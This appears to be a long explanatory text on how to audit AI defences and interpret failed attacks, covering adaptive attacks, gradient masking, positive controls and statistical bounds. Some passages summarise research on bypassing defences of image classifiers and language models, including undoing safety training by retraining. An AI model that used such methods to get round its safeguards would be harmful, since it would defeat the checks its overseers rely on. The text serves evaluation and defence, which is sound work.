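By 2017, attempts to make image classifiers resist adversarial examples had mostly failed, and some researchers were trying to detect and reject such images instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, examined ten detection methods from seven papers and defeated them all. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. Three of the ten used a neural network to recognise adversarial examples, and two of these caught at least 98% of them on images of handwritten digits when the attacker didn't know about the detector. Carlini and Wagner also designed attacks to fool both the classifier and one of these two detectors.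 These attacks succeeded every time, and needed to alter the images only about 10% more than attacks on the classifier alone.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from a leading machine-learning conference. Seven of them made the gradient unavailable, random or misleading. As with hiding the similarity score at the border gate, the attacker could no longer tell which change helped. The adversarial examples still existed, and Athalye and colleagues found them by approximating the missing information. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partially. The designers of one defence had measured an accuracy of 32.8% under their strongest attack and dismissed a stronger one as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues carried out an attack of that kind and reduced accuracy to zero.

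The two defences that held used adversarial training, in which developers train the model on adversarial examples labelled with the right answers. Even the better of the two classified only 47% of images correctly under attack. Adversarial training remains robust in practice, according to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), but it works less well for large models, and protection against one type of attack does not carry over to others.

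Designers responded by testing more carefully. In 2017 almost none had tried adaptive attacks, which attackers design with knowledge of the defence they face, but by 2020 nearly all had. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) circumvented all thirteen of the recent defences they examined, although the designers of nearly all of them had run adaptive attacks. They needed no new techniques, and their attacks were simpler than the ones the designers had tried. Often the designers had reused an attack that broke an earlier defence without adapting it to their own. Tramèr and colleagues concluded only that the tests had been inadequate, not that the ideas behind the defences were worthless.

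The same thing happened with language models. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 defences, most of them more than 90% of the time, although the designers of most had reported near-zero attack success rates. *Adaptive Model Inversion Attacks Generalize a Privacy-Robustness Tradeoff* (2026) describes a similar problem with defences meant to stop attackers from reconstructing training data. Simple changes to the standard attacks recovered substantially more of the data.

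Together, the studies from 2017, 2018 and 2020 examined 32 defences and broke 30 of them at least partially. The 32 were not a random sample, so this 94% rate is not the probability that the next defence will fail. But there is little sign that the attackers picked easy targets. Carlini and Wagner examined the first seven papers to propose detection methods. Athalye and colleagues covered every defence at the conference that claimed to resist white-box attacks, except for two with mathematical proofs. Tramèr and colleagues chose defences that illustrated different ideas, and reported on all of them. A fairer objection is that these studies mostly assumed white-box access, so some of the broken defences might still hinder an attacker who can only send queries.

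### What an auditor can conclude from a null result

The value of a null result depends on how likely the test was to find an attack if there was one. Suppose the auditor of the border gate initially thinks there is a 50% chance that some permitted attack would refute the claim, and the testers then report that no attack succeeded. If their methods would find such an attack in only one vulnerable gate out of ten, this result lowers the probability to 47%. If their methods would find it in nineteen out of twenty, the same result lowers the probability to about 5%.

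The record of broken defences suggests that designers' own tests are often closer to the first case. More attempts don't necessarily help. If a tester had sent one of the 2017 detectors thousands of adversarial examples made without taking the detector into account, it would have caught nearly all of them. Before giving a null result much weight, an auditor therefore needs evidence that the test could have found a weakness. It also matters who ran the test, because designers may be tempted to stop once their defence seems to work. Böhme recommends rewards for outsiders who report flaws. An unclaimed large reward is some evidence that an attack is hard to find, at least for people who would rather be paid by the owner than use the attack themselves.

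Attackers may also soon need less expertise. Tramèr and colleagues insisted that adaptive attacks could not be automated. Five years later, *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) reported that a language model had broken 21% of a set of real published defences on its own, and models have improved considerably since. An auditor who thinks an attack is unlikely because few people have the skill to develop it should take this into account.

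For the border gate, the auditor can write that two experienced testers who knew the design spent three weeks trying permitted disguises and never got through. The auditor cannot conclude from this that no attack exists. Without knowing how good the testers were at finding attacks, the auditor also cannot conclude that every permitted attack succeeds in fewer than 1 in 1,000 visits.

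## What makes a failed attack good evidence?

The null result at the border gate is stronger evidence if the testers were good at finding weaknesses. The auditor has to judge their skill from how they searched and how well they do against systems with known weaknesses.

A failed search can sometimes support a general conclusion. *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks* (Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari, 2026) considers attackers who reword a sentence of financial news so that a classifier misjudges its tone. If every rewording the testers try fails, the result agrees with the paper's worst-case theory only if, roughly, every permitted rewording is close to one they tried. Meeting this covering condition may be feasible for small changes of a few kinds, but not for photographs, so testers of image classifiers have to search where they expect weaknesses.

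### Adaptive testing

Carlini and colleagues recommend that adaptive testers ask why the defence might stop existing attacks, and then change those attacks or invent new ones. Running well-known attacks with their default settings isn't enough, because researchers chose those settings to work against earlier defences. Suppose the gate's new check rejects faces that don't move naturally, and it stops every printed mask. Testing forty more would add little evidence. An adaptive tester would find out what the check measures and concentrate on disguises that might satisfy it.

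Much of this work can follow a simple loop that Nasr and colleagues describe for language models: propose some attacks, score how close each came to success, and use the best to propose the next ones. A person or another language model can propose the attacks. The attacks should also differ from one another and from any the developer used in training. Two of the best-known attacks on image classifiers are identical apart from a random first step, so running both is hardly better than running one.

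Even a suitable attack can fail because of a mistake in how the testers applied it. Carlini and colleagues list checks for this, including the following:

| Check | Error it can reveal |
|---|---|
| Double the number of search steps and see whether more attacks succeed | The testers stopped the search too early |
| Start the search from ten or more random points | The search got stuck near its first starting point |
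| Remove the defence and attack what remains | The attack is faulty, or a part with no security purpose is blocking it |
| Fix the random choices in a defence that relies on chance | The attack would fail even without the randomness |
| Aim for particular wrong answers as well as for any wrong answer | The search overlooked an easier target |

An attack can fail because it ran for too few steps. White-box attacks on small photographs usually need fewer than 1,000 steps, but black-box attacks may need more than 100,000 queries, so a black-box test that stops at 1,000 queries may be far too short.

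Testers should also combine the results of different attacks input by input. Suppose one attack breaks 50 of 100 images and another breaks the other 50. Each has a success rate of 50%, but an attacker who can choose between them breaks every image.

Carlini and colleagues warn against following their own list mechanically. A useless defence could pass every check, and some of the strongest defences of the time didn't meet all of them.

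### Gradient masking

Most white-box attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient. Seven of the nine defences that Athalye and colleagues examined made the gradient useless without removing the adversarial examples, which is called gradient masking. For instance, a defence might round every pixel value before the model sees it. A tiny change to a pixel then usually has no effect, so the gradient is zero and doesn't show the attacker how to change the image. A slightly larger change still gets through the rounding and can produce a wrong answer.

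Athalye and colleagues describe several warning signs. One is that black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks. An attacker with full access to a model can also run every black-box attack, so their best result should never be worse than a black-box attacker's. If it is, the white-box attack probably relied on misleading gradients.

Another sign that an attack isn't working properly is that it doesn't reach 100% success when testers allow unlimited changes. With no limit, an attacker could replace a photograph of a cat with one of a dog, so the attack should always succeed. If it still fails on some images, its failures under a strict limit are poor evidence. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) reports this sign for a published defence, Adversarial Interpolation, which classified some images correctly even when a standard attack could change them without limit.

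A failed attack is also suspicious if one large step along the gradient works better than many small ones, if random guessing finds adversarial examples that the gradient search missed, or if raising the limit on changes to the input doesn't raise the success rate.

These signs don't reveal every case of gradient masking. Gradient-free attacks are the usual check, but Carlini and colleagues note that a defence with random elements can defeat them too. A developer can also cause masking without intending to. Li and others found that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings, according to *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026), a review by a single independent researcher.

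### How much depends on the tool

Testers usually take an attack from a software library, and several libraries may offer their own versions of the same attack. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient-based attacks on up to nine image classifiers. To make the comparison fair, it stopped each attack after 2,000 operations per image, counting every model run and every gradient computation as an operation. It then recorded the smallest change that fooled the model.

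They also needed a standard to compare the attacks with. Nobody knows the smallest change that would fool a model on a given image, so they used the smallest that any of the attacks had found. For each attack, they plotted the share of images that the model still classified correctly against the size of the permitted change. A strong attack makes this curve fall quickly and leaves a small area under it. The attack's optimality is:

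(R − A) / (R − A\*)

Here A is the area under the attack's curve, and A\* is the area for the best results of all attacks combined. R is the area that would remain if no attack ever succeeded. If R is 9, A\* is 3 and A is 6, the optimality is 50%. An attack that always found the smallest known change would score 100%.

One leading attack, APGD, scored 90.9% on small photographs in its original implementation and about 26% in a widely used library, ART. Both figures are for changes measured by the sum of all pixel differences. The gap arose mainly because ART's version, by default, restarted the search from five random points instead of one and used up its budget before looking for smaller changes. With a larger budget, the gap would probably shrink.

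However, the original code isn't always better. On larger photographs, and with two other measures of size, the original version of APGD scored 36.2% and 39.1%, while the version in the AdvLib library scored 95.9% and 97%. The two versions used different loss functions by default.

A robustness figure therefore depends on the attack tool as well as the model. Two auditors could attack the same classifier with different implementations of APGD, and one could find it far more robust than the other did. The check with unlimited changes wouldn't necessarily reveal the weaker implementation. One implementation of another standard attack succeeded on every image when the changes had no limit, but its optimality was only 55.6% because it made much larger changes than necessary.

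In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) found that no attack implementation reached an average optimality of 100%, so auditors should run several and count an image as broken if any of them succeeds. They add that a model certified with a weak attack may still be easy to fool with a better one. Their evidence covers only gradient-based attacks on image classifiers, but testers of other systems also rely on shared software and default settings.

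### Why a fixed set of attacks goes stale

A certification body might want every auditor to run the same approved attacks so that results are comparable and designers can't choose weak attacks. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, gave lower accuracy than the designers had reported for nearly all of more than 50 defences, often by over 10 percentage points. But according to Talluri, researchers still dispute how reliable such sets are. A later attack by Guo and others outperformed AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

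Developers can also prepare for a published test by training on the listed attacks, or by adjusting the system's answers to the test cases without fixing the underlying flaw. Nasr and colleagues tested two defences that used extra instructions to protect language models. They measured attack success rates as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks, but an adaptive search raised the rates above 95%.

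A fixed set of attacks is still useful for comparing versions of a system and quickly rejecting weak ones. If every attack in the set fails, the auditor learns only that the system resists those attacks, perhaps because its developer knew about them and prepared for them.

### Positive controls and planted flaws

Testers can measure their own ability by attacking a system they know to be vulnerable, called a positive control. If the attack fails there too, its failure on the real system is very weak evidence of security. The simplest control for a new attack is an older defence that other researchers have broken. But an attack that works on one defence may fail on another for technical reasons, so the control should resemble the system under test as closely as possible.

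*Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) describes how to turn the defended model itself into a control that is known to have adversarial examples. For each photograph, the testers make some copies with changes well below the permitted limit and at least one with a change exactly at the limit. They replace the model's last layer with a new one trained to separate the two groups, and keep the rest of the model. The original photograph belongs to the first group, so any copy in the second group is now an adversarial example. The testers then run their original attack on this altered model. They also try random changes, to check that the planted example isn't too easy to find.

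Of 13 published evaluations, 11 failed this test. A defence can still be strong if its evaluation fails, but these 11 defences were all weak. Other researchers had already broken nine of them, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two with stronger attacks.

Systems that try to detect adversarial examples need another control, because an attack that ignores the detector might still pass the basic test. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore add a reversed version of the test, in which the attack must find an altered image that the detector rejects, and they require the attack to pass both.

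Auditors can test a whole team in a similar way. Suppose an independent engineer prepares ten copies of the border gate's software, each with one planted flaw, and the auditor mixes them with five unaltered copies. The testers get the same access and time for each copy as for the real gate, but they don't know how many copies have flaws. They find 6 of the 10 planted flaws.

The auditor can now estimate that this team, working in this way, finds roughly 60% of flaws like the planted ones. Because only ten flaws were planted, the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 26% to 88%. If the auditor had put the probability that the gate has such a flaw at 50%, a null result from a team that finds 60% of them would lower it to 29%. It would fall to only 42% if the team finds 26% of such flaws, and to 11% if it finds 88%.

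The auditor should also look at which planted flaws the team missed. Perhaps five of the flaws involved printed patterns and five involved silicone masks, and the team found all the pattern flaws but only one of the mask flaws. Their null result on the real gate would then be fairly good evidence about patterns but poor evidence about masks. It would be very little evidence about kinds of attack that the engineer didn't think of when planting the flaws. Planted flaws can also be easier to find than real ones, especially if they leave traces in the software.

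### What access auditors need

How much testers can find also depends on what the supplier lets them see. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) compare several levels of access in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. They use "outside-the-box" for information about how developers built and deployed a system, which testers can use alongside access to the system itself.

| Access | What auditors can do | What they might find at the gate |
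|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Choose inputs and study the outputs | A disguise that opens the gate |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal information, such as scores | A disguise that almost works and could be improved |
| White-box | Also follow gradients, study the model's internal workings and retrain it | A pattern that no person would have thought of |
| Outside-the-box | Read code, training data and internal test results, and question staff | A weakness that the supplier's own tests had already suggested |

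With white-box access, auditors can also alter the numbers inside a model instead of its input. Some failures are easier to find this way, and a model that resists such changes gives stronger assurance about its worst case. A successful attack of this kind is less certain to show that the model would fail in use, because it may rely on an internal state that no real input would produce. Auditors can also retrain the model, which can reveal abilities that its developer has suppressed. Several research groups found that they could almost entirely undo a language model's safety training by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples.

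Access to a supplier's documents and staff mainly saves auditors time and helps them direct the search. Carlini and colleagues report that Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding nine defences as evaluating their security. Auditors with the supplier's code could have spent that time on attacks. The supplier's staff also know how to get the most out of their own model. After the testing organisation METR audited one of its models, the AI company Anthropic wrote that it could have helped METR find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's planned method.

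*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit should include at least black-box access, because it shows how the system behaves in practice and carries less risk than deeper access. Black-box testing also works on any kind of model. These are good reasons to include black-box tests, but not to rely on them alone. For the gate, testers could search for disguises with full access to the model, then try the best ones on a real gate with its own camera and lighting. The extra access would help them find weaknesses, but they would measure how often the disguises work using only the access the attacker has.

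The benefit of white-box access is less clear for language models. Casper and colleagues point out that the text strings Zou and others found in 2023 came from white-box attacks on openly available models. But in 2025, Nasr and colleagues still found gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and generally recommended methods that work directly on text. In a contest they ran with over 500 participants, the participants succeeded in every scenario, while the fixed attacks succeeded in none. An auditor of a language model may gain more from skilled people than from access to its parameters.

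Suppliers worry that deeper access will expose trade secrets or let somebody copy the model. Casper and colleagues suggest giving auditors remote access to run their analyses without letting them download the parameters, or having them work in a secure room at the developer's site. Financial auditors and nuclear inspectors already work under similar arrangements. But as far as was publicly known in January 2024, external auditors of the leading AI systems had received only black-box access and limited documentation.

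### Independence and incentives

Designers may be tempted to stop once their defence seems to work, so Carlini and colleagues ask them to change their frame of mind completely and try to prove themselves wrong. Carlini and colleagues would still like others to repeat the evaluation, but they counted only about one paper re-examining earlier defences for every ten proposing new ones.

A supplier that chooses and pays its outside auditors can pick the least demanding ones, and auditors who need the business have a reason not to insist on more access or a longer test. Casper and colleagues describe how this could lead to steadily weaker audits. They also note that METR had close relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, the two companies whose models it audited, and that the details were not public. This does not show that METR's audits were lenient, but outsiders had no way to check.

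Auditors can test a system better when its engineers explain how it works, but this help can make the test less independent, because the engineers could steer the testers away from a weak point. A reasonable compromise is for the auditor to decide what to ask and for the supplier to answer, with a record of both. At the gate, the border agency could choose and pay the testers. Planted flaws also help the agency spot a team that makes little effort, because such a team will probably miss most of them.

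### What the report of a failed attack must record

The statement "We attacked the gate and failed" doesn't show whether the testers spent an afternoon or a year trying. Casper and colleagues conclude that readers need to know what access the auditors had and what methods they used to interpret an audit properly. For the search procedure, the report should name the attacks, the software and version used for each, and all the settings. It should also explain how the testers adapted the attacks to the defence and give the results of any positive controls. Carlini and colleagues prefer a few varied, carefully tuned attacks to a long table of similar ones.

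The budget includes people and their experience, working hours, money, queries and computing time. For the gate, the report might describe two testers who worked for 15 days and tried 40 disguises in 600 visits. It should also list what the testers could see and use, and any access the supplier refused. If they never saw the similarity score, readers should know that they lacked the most useful signal.

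The parties should agree in advance on the stopping rule, which states when the test ends. They could stop after 15 working days, or earlier if a disguise gets through often enough to refute the claim. Without a rule, testers may give up when they run out of easy ideas, or a supplier may end the test just as the disguises begin to improve. The report should also show how the search progressed. The testers had probably exhausted their approach if the best disguise reached a similarity score of 0.55 on the third day and nothing beat it in the next twelve, but they ran out of time if the best score was still rising on the last day.

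## How much does a run of failed attacks show?

The two testers at the border gate made 600 visits in disguise, and the gate stayed shut every time. An auditor can use a run of failures like this to calculate an upper limit on the attack success rate. The calculation is simple, but it depends on assumptions that attack tests often violate.

### The rule of three

Assume for now that every visit has the same chance p of success and that no visit affects another. One visit then fails with probability 1 − p, and n visits all fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of 600 failures in a row would be 0.24% if p were 1% and 55% if p were 0.1%, so after such a run the auditor can rule out a rate of 1% but not 0.1%.

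By convention, auditors rule out every rate at which a result this good would have a probability below 5%. The highest rate that remains is the upper confidence bound at the 95% level, and it solves the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For 600 visits the solution is 0.498%, or about 1 in 200. Taking logarithms of both sides leads to a shortcut. The equation becomes n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −2.996, and when p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

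p ≈ 3/n

This is the rule of three. It gives 0.5% for 600 visits, which is close enough for most purposes.

The claim about the gate sets a limit of 1 in 1,000, five times stricter than 600 visits can support. To support it, the testers need 2,995 visits (ln 0.05 / ln 0.999, rounded up). At their pace of 40 a day, that would take 75 working days instead of 15. A limit of 1 in a million would take about three million visits, so testers need other methods for rates that low.

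The 95% means that an auditor who always calculates bounds this way will set them too low in at most 5% of tests. It doesn't mean that this particular gate has a 95% probability of meeting the limit, because that also depends on what the auditor had reason to believe beforehand. Other confidence levels are also in use. The FIDO Alliance, an industry association that certifies fingerprint and face readers, sets an 80% level in its *Biometrics Requirements* (2025) for the rate at which a reader accepts the wrong person by accident. At 80%, the gate would need only 1,609 visits, so a bound means little without its confidence level.

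According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug-safety evidence, the rule of three first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to apply it to side effects that never occurred in their trials. If 1,500 patients take a drug and none has a stroke, the risk of a stroke could still be as high as 1 in 500. When a study reports zero events, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how many patients the investigators followed, for how long, and how thoroughly they looked. The rule doesn't account for how thoroughly they looked.

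A small number of attempts, even if all of them fail, gives only a weak upper bound on an attack's success rate. *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents* (2026) reproduced the best-known techniques from four earlier attack studies against recent language models that operate a web browser. None of the 40 attempts succeeded. Even if the attempts were independent, the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate would be 7.2%.

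### When an attack succeeds

Suppose the gate opens once in the 600 visits. The auditor now has to rule out the rates at which one success *or fewer* would be improbable. The statisticians C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published the general method in 1934. For x successes in n independent trials, the upper bound is the value of p that solves

sum over k from 0 to x of C(n, k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05

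Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the n trials succeed. With x = 0, only the term (1 − p)ⁿ remains, so the equation is the same as before. With x = 1, the equation becomes (1 − p)ⁿ + n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ = 0.05, which a computer can solve immediately.

| Successes | Upper bound after 600 visits | Visits needed to support 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 2,995 |
| 1 | 0.79% | 4,742 |
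| 2 | 1.05% | 6,294 |

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) uses a two-sided version, which replaces 0.05 with 0.025 to calculate a lower bound as well. The gate would then need 3,688 visits without a success. Auditors who only have to show that the rate is low enough can use the one-sided version, but their report should state which version they used.

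Nazeri and colleagues apply these bounds to the chance that a language model gives a harmful answer to one fixed prompt. As they collect more answers, the upper bound falls steadily, then jumps each time a harmful answer appears. A supplier free to choose when to stop would therefore stop just before a jump. Extending a test in good faith also makes it easier to pass. Suppose the testers plan 2,995 visits, the gate opens once, and they decide to continue to 4,742. A gate whose true rate is exactly 1 in 1,000 then has two chances to pass, and its probability of passing rises from 5% to 7.6%. The stopping rule should therefore cover extensions, and the auditor should calculate the bound for the whole plan.

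A test can also be inconclusive. The international standard *Biometric performance testing and reporting* (ISO/IEC, 2021) includes a chart that sorts results into those that support a claimed error rate, those that refute it and those that do neither. For the gate, no successes in 2,995 visits would support the claim, seven or more would refute it, and one to six would do neither. Once a disguise has worked, the testers should wear it again, because counting more random visits is a slow way to settle the question. If it gets through five times in the next 100 visits, the claim is false, however well the gate did against the other disguises.

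### Passing with a rate that is too high

The same formula gives the probability of false certification, which is the chance that a bad system passes the test. A gate that admits impostors in 1 in 500 visits has twice the allowed rate, but it has a 30% chance of getting through a 600-visit test without admitting one.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates the upper bound on the failure rate for the sets of prompts that developers use to check whether a language model produces harmful output. One popular set contains 520 prompts. If none of them produces harm, the upper bound is 0.57%, or 1 in 174. A model with a true rate of 1 in 1,000, which is below that bound, has a 59% chance of passing (0.999⁵²⁰ = 0.594). A clean result on this set is therefore poor evidence that the rate is much lower than 1 in 174. The largest of the eight sets that Kaur examined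 has 2,100 prompts, and the same model would pass it 12% of the time.

Kaur works for APIsec, a security vendor that may benefit if buyers distrust cheap standard tests. But the figures in the previous paragraph follow from the formula, and recalculation gives the same values. Kaur also thinks that critics who dismiss such tests altogether go too far. A model with a harm rate of 1 in 100 would pass the 520-prompt test only 0.5% of the time, so the set is large enough to detect failures that common.

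### One expert, a hundred attempts

All these calculations require n independent trials, but people often miscount them. Suppose an expert sends a language model 100 prompts, each a reworked version of the last, and none succeeds. Counting these as 100 trials gives an upper bound of 3%. But the expert chose each prompt in response to the previous answer, so the prompts are neither independent nor alike. Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial, and says counting the prompts separately is the most likely way for an evaluator to misuse the method in their own favour. *Cortex* (2026), a technical report on coding agents, also treats an adaptive attack of several rounds as one trial, with its own fixed budget.

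With n = 1, the upper bound is 95%, which is nearly useless. Five failed campaigns by different experts who share no notes would lower it to 45%, and the auditor would need 59 to get it below 5%.

A bound from campaigns limits the chance that a whole campaign of this kind succeeds, but the claim about the gate concerns the chance that a given disguise succeeds on one visit. The testers spent most of their 15 days searching, adjusting a disguise after each failure, so the 600 visits were not 600 trials of any one attack. To measure the chance per visit, the testers can first search for good disguises, then stop adjusting the best ones and repeat each of them many times, counting each whole visit of up to three tries as one trial.

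Published results don't always make the unit clear. Kaur discusses a test of Claude 2 that Anthropic reported in 2023, in which 4 of 328 prompts produced a response that the judge found more harmful than a standard refusal. With prompts as the unit, the 95% interval runs from 0.33% to 3.09%. However, Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. Users receive single responses, but nobody can calculate the rate per response from the published numbers.

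### Disguises of the same type

Trials can be dependent even when nobody adapts anything. Suppose the testers' 40 disguises belong to eight types, such as paper masks and printed glasses, with 75 visits for each type. If the gate's software is good at recognising paper, it will probably reject every paper mask. After the first few fail, the remaining visits in paper masks add little evidence.

Statisticians measure this with the intra-cluster correlation ρ. It is 0 if two visits with the same type of disguise are no more alike than any other two, and 1 if all visits with one type have the same result. When each type has m visits, the design effect is

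1 + (m − 1)ρ

Dividing the number of visits by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With m = 75 and a modest ρ of 0.1, the design effect is 8.4, so the 600 visits count as about 71 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from 0.5% to 4.1%. If ρ were 1, the visits would count as only eight independent ones, one for each type, and the bound would be 31%.

This correction is rough. Kaur notes that the Clopper-Pearson method needs a whole number of independent trials, and recommends modelling the dependence directly, for example with a beta-binomial model, in which the success rate varies from type to type. For the same eight types and the same ρ, the beta-binomial gives an upper bound of 1.8%. The two methods' bounds differ by a factor of more than two, but both are far above 0.5%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) compared several ways of calculating intervals on simulated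 clusters of test questions. Only the intervals from a Bayesian method that modelled the clusters contained the true value as often as they should at every sample size.

Values of ρ above 0.1 do occur. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, put 120 prompts to four models five times each. The correlation between answers to the same prompt was 0.258, so the 2,400 answers gave as much information as 407 independent ones. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), counting every paraphrase and repeated answer separately would have inflated the sample size more than a hundredfold. Neither study measured attacks on a gate, so an auditor can't apply their values to one.

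The auditor can't estimate ρ from a null result either. If every visit failed, the results don't vary between types, so a correlation can't be calculated. Some software estimates uncertainty by resampling the clusters, and it returns an interval of zero width if they all have the same result. *Cortex* warns against mistaking this for certainty. The auditor has to take ρ from earlier tests in which some disguises worked, or assume a cautious value.

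Attempts also cluster by person. ISO/IEC describes "wolves", whose faces or fingerprints match other people's unusually often, and "lambs", who are unusually easy to impersonate. A test with three volunteers may include no wolves, however many visits each volunteer makes. According to the standard, its basic formula for uncertainty is generally not valid if the number of attempts is used in place of the number of people.

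The bound depends heavily on whether the pairs compared are independent. An earlier version of the FIDO rules, the FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Biometrics Requirements* (2021), allows a laboratory to test 245 people, compare each with every other and apply the rule of three to the 29,890 pairs. If there are no false matches, this gives a bound of 0.01%. Strictly independent pairs can't share a person, so 245 people provide only 122 of them, which would support a bound of 2.4%. The right figure is somewhere in between. ISO/IEC accepts that comparing everybody with everybody reduces the uncertainty, since the correlations between pairs can be low, but adds that these correlations reduce the confidence compared with the same number of independent pairs.

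### Can the test distinguish safe gates from unsafe ones?

Campaigns are too expensive to repeat 59 times, so the auditor needs another way to judge the evidence from one or two. A gate is unsafe if some permitted disguise succeeds more often than the limit of 1 in 1,000, and safe if none does. Let q₁ be the chance that a campaign succeeds against an unsafe gate, and q₀ the chance that it succeeds against a safe one. q₀ needn't be zero, because a safe gate can open by luck. A gate that admits an impostor once in 2,000 visits meets the limit, yet it would open at least once in 26% of 600-visit tests.

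If n independent campaigns all fail, the likelihood ratio is

[(1 − q₁) / (1 − q₀)]ⁿ

The auditor multiplies the earlier odds that the gate is unsafe by this ratio. A ratio close to 0 is strong evidence of safety, and a ratio of 1 is no evidence.

Suppose an attack campaign succeeds against 90% of unsafe gates and 10% of safe ones. A failed campaign is then one-ninth as likely if the gate is unsafe as if it is safe (0.1/0.9). If the auditor initially puts the probability that the gate is unsafe at 50%, one failed campaign lowers it to 10%, and a second by an independent team lowers it to 1.2%.

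Suppose the testers use a looser criterion and count any visit in which the similarity score comes near the threshold as a success. They still succeed against 90% of unsafe gates, but also against 85% of safe ones. One null result now has a ratio of 0.1/0.15, or about 0.67, and lowers the probability that the gate is unsafe only from 50% to 40%. Five null results would leave it at 12%, still higher than after a single campaign of the first kind. If the campaign succeeded equally often against safe and unsafe gates, its failure would be no evidence of safety, however high its attack success rate.

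The 520-prompt test also provides weak evidence if harmful answers are rare. Kaur compares a harm rate of 1 in 1,000 with one of 1 in 2,000. Getting no harmful answers in 520 prompts is 0.77 times as likely at the higher rate as at the lower one, which would move an auditor's probability for the higher rate from 50% to 44%.

Kaur uses how bad each possible mistake would be to calculate the ratio an auditor should demand. If the border agency considers buying an unsafe gate 50 times worse than delaying a safe one, and starts from even odds, it needs a ratio of 1/50 or less. Reaching that ratio takes two campaigns of the first kind. In the caption to a table of such cases, Kaur claims that the evidence from a good campaign and from five poor ones differs by two orders of magnitude, but the table lists 3.17 and 2.92 bits (one bit halves the odds), which are nearly equal. This error doesn't affect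 the formula.

The main weakness of this calculation is its uncertain inputs. Positive controls are used to estimate q₁, but ten planted flaws narrowed it only to between 26% and 88%. If q₁ were 26% and q₀ still 10%, one null result would lower the probability only from 50% to 45%. q₀ is harder to measure because it requires a gate that the auditor already knows to be safe. Kaur suggests using an upper limit for q₀, which is cautious because a higher q₀ makes a null result count for less.

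### Attacks outside the sample

The 0.5% bound from 600 visits applies to the average success rate across the disguises the testers tried, weighted by how often they tried each one, but the claim about the gate concerns the best disguise an attacker could choose. With 40 disguises, each had 15 visits, and 15 failures give an upper bound of 18% on the success rate of any one disguise. Suppose 39 of the disguises never work and the fortieth works in a tenth of visits. The average is then 0.25%, which is within the bound, and there is a 21% chance that all 15 visits with the fortieth disguise fail. An impostor who wore that disguise every time would succeed at a hundred times the claimed maximum rate.

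To show at the 95% level that all 40 disguises meet the limit, the testers would need 2,995 visits without a success for each, or 119,800 in total. That would take about twelve years at their present pace. They will have to choose a few disguises for the long runs, and the result will depend on how good that choice is.

The FIDO Alliance's 2021 procedure avoids some of the averaging by requiring a separate success rate for each type of fake, and every type must stay within the limit. Laboratories make 15 fakes of each type, one for each volunteer, and present every fake ten times. However, they compare the limit with the observed rate, not with an upper bound on the true rate. Where the limit is 7%, a type passes with 10 successes in 150 presentations, although the true rate could be as high as 11% even if all 150 were independent. The alliance assumes that suppliers will aim well below the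 limit to be sure of passing.

None of this covers a type of attack that nobody tried, like the patterned spectacles that no ordinary traveller wore. Kaur points out that a null result bounds the success rate only for the mix of attacks tested. If the type that works is rare in that mix but common among real attackers, nearly all of those attackers could succeed, however tight the test's bound. The FIDO Alliance likewise states that its rate of accidental matches gives no information about a dedicated attack.

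A further assumption has to link the attacks in the test to those outside it. For ordinary accuracy, Schweighofer and colleagues do this by requiring independent samples from the domain in which the system will operate. Drug trials similarly assume that future patients will resemble those in the trial. The equivalent assumption for an audit, that attackers will use the same disguises as the testers in the same proportions, is implausible because attackers prefer whatever works. Drawing disguise types at random from a complete catalogue would be more defensible. Yet if eight types drawn this way all proved useless, up to 31% of the types in a large catalogue could still work, and attackers would look for those.

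Data on real attacks could help test such an assumption, but little is available. Kaur compared two popular sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries, and found the prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. This shows that the sets don't represent ordinary use, but they might still resemble what attackers send. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to check this against.

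The most useful assumption for the gate is that no permitted disguise works better than the best one the testers found. Statistics can't establish this, but a better search makes it more credible. An auditor could then report that the best disguise failed in all 2,995 visits, so its success rate is below 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. The auditor should add that applying this limit to every permitted disguise assumes the testers missed nothing better. The border agency can check the limit with simple arithmetic, but to judge the assumption it should ask to see the planted flaws the testers missed.

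## How can success rates too low to observe be estimated?

A language model that refuses a dangerous request 9,999 times out of 10,000 would pass most tests, but an attacker may be able to send the request 10,000 times. If each attempt succeeds with probability 1 in 10,000, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.632

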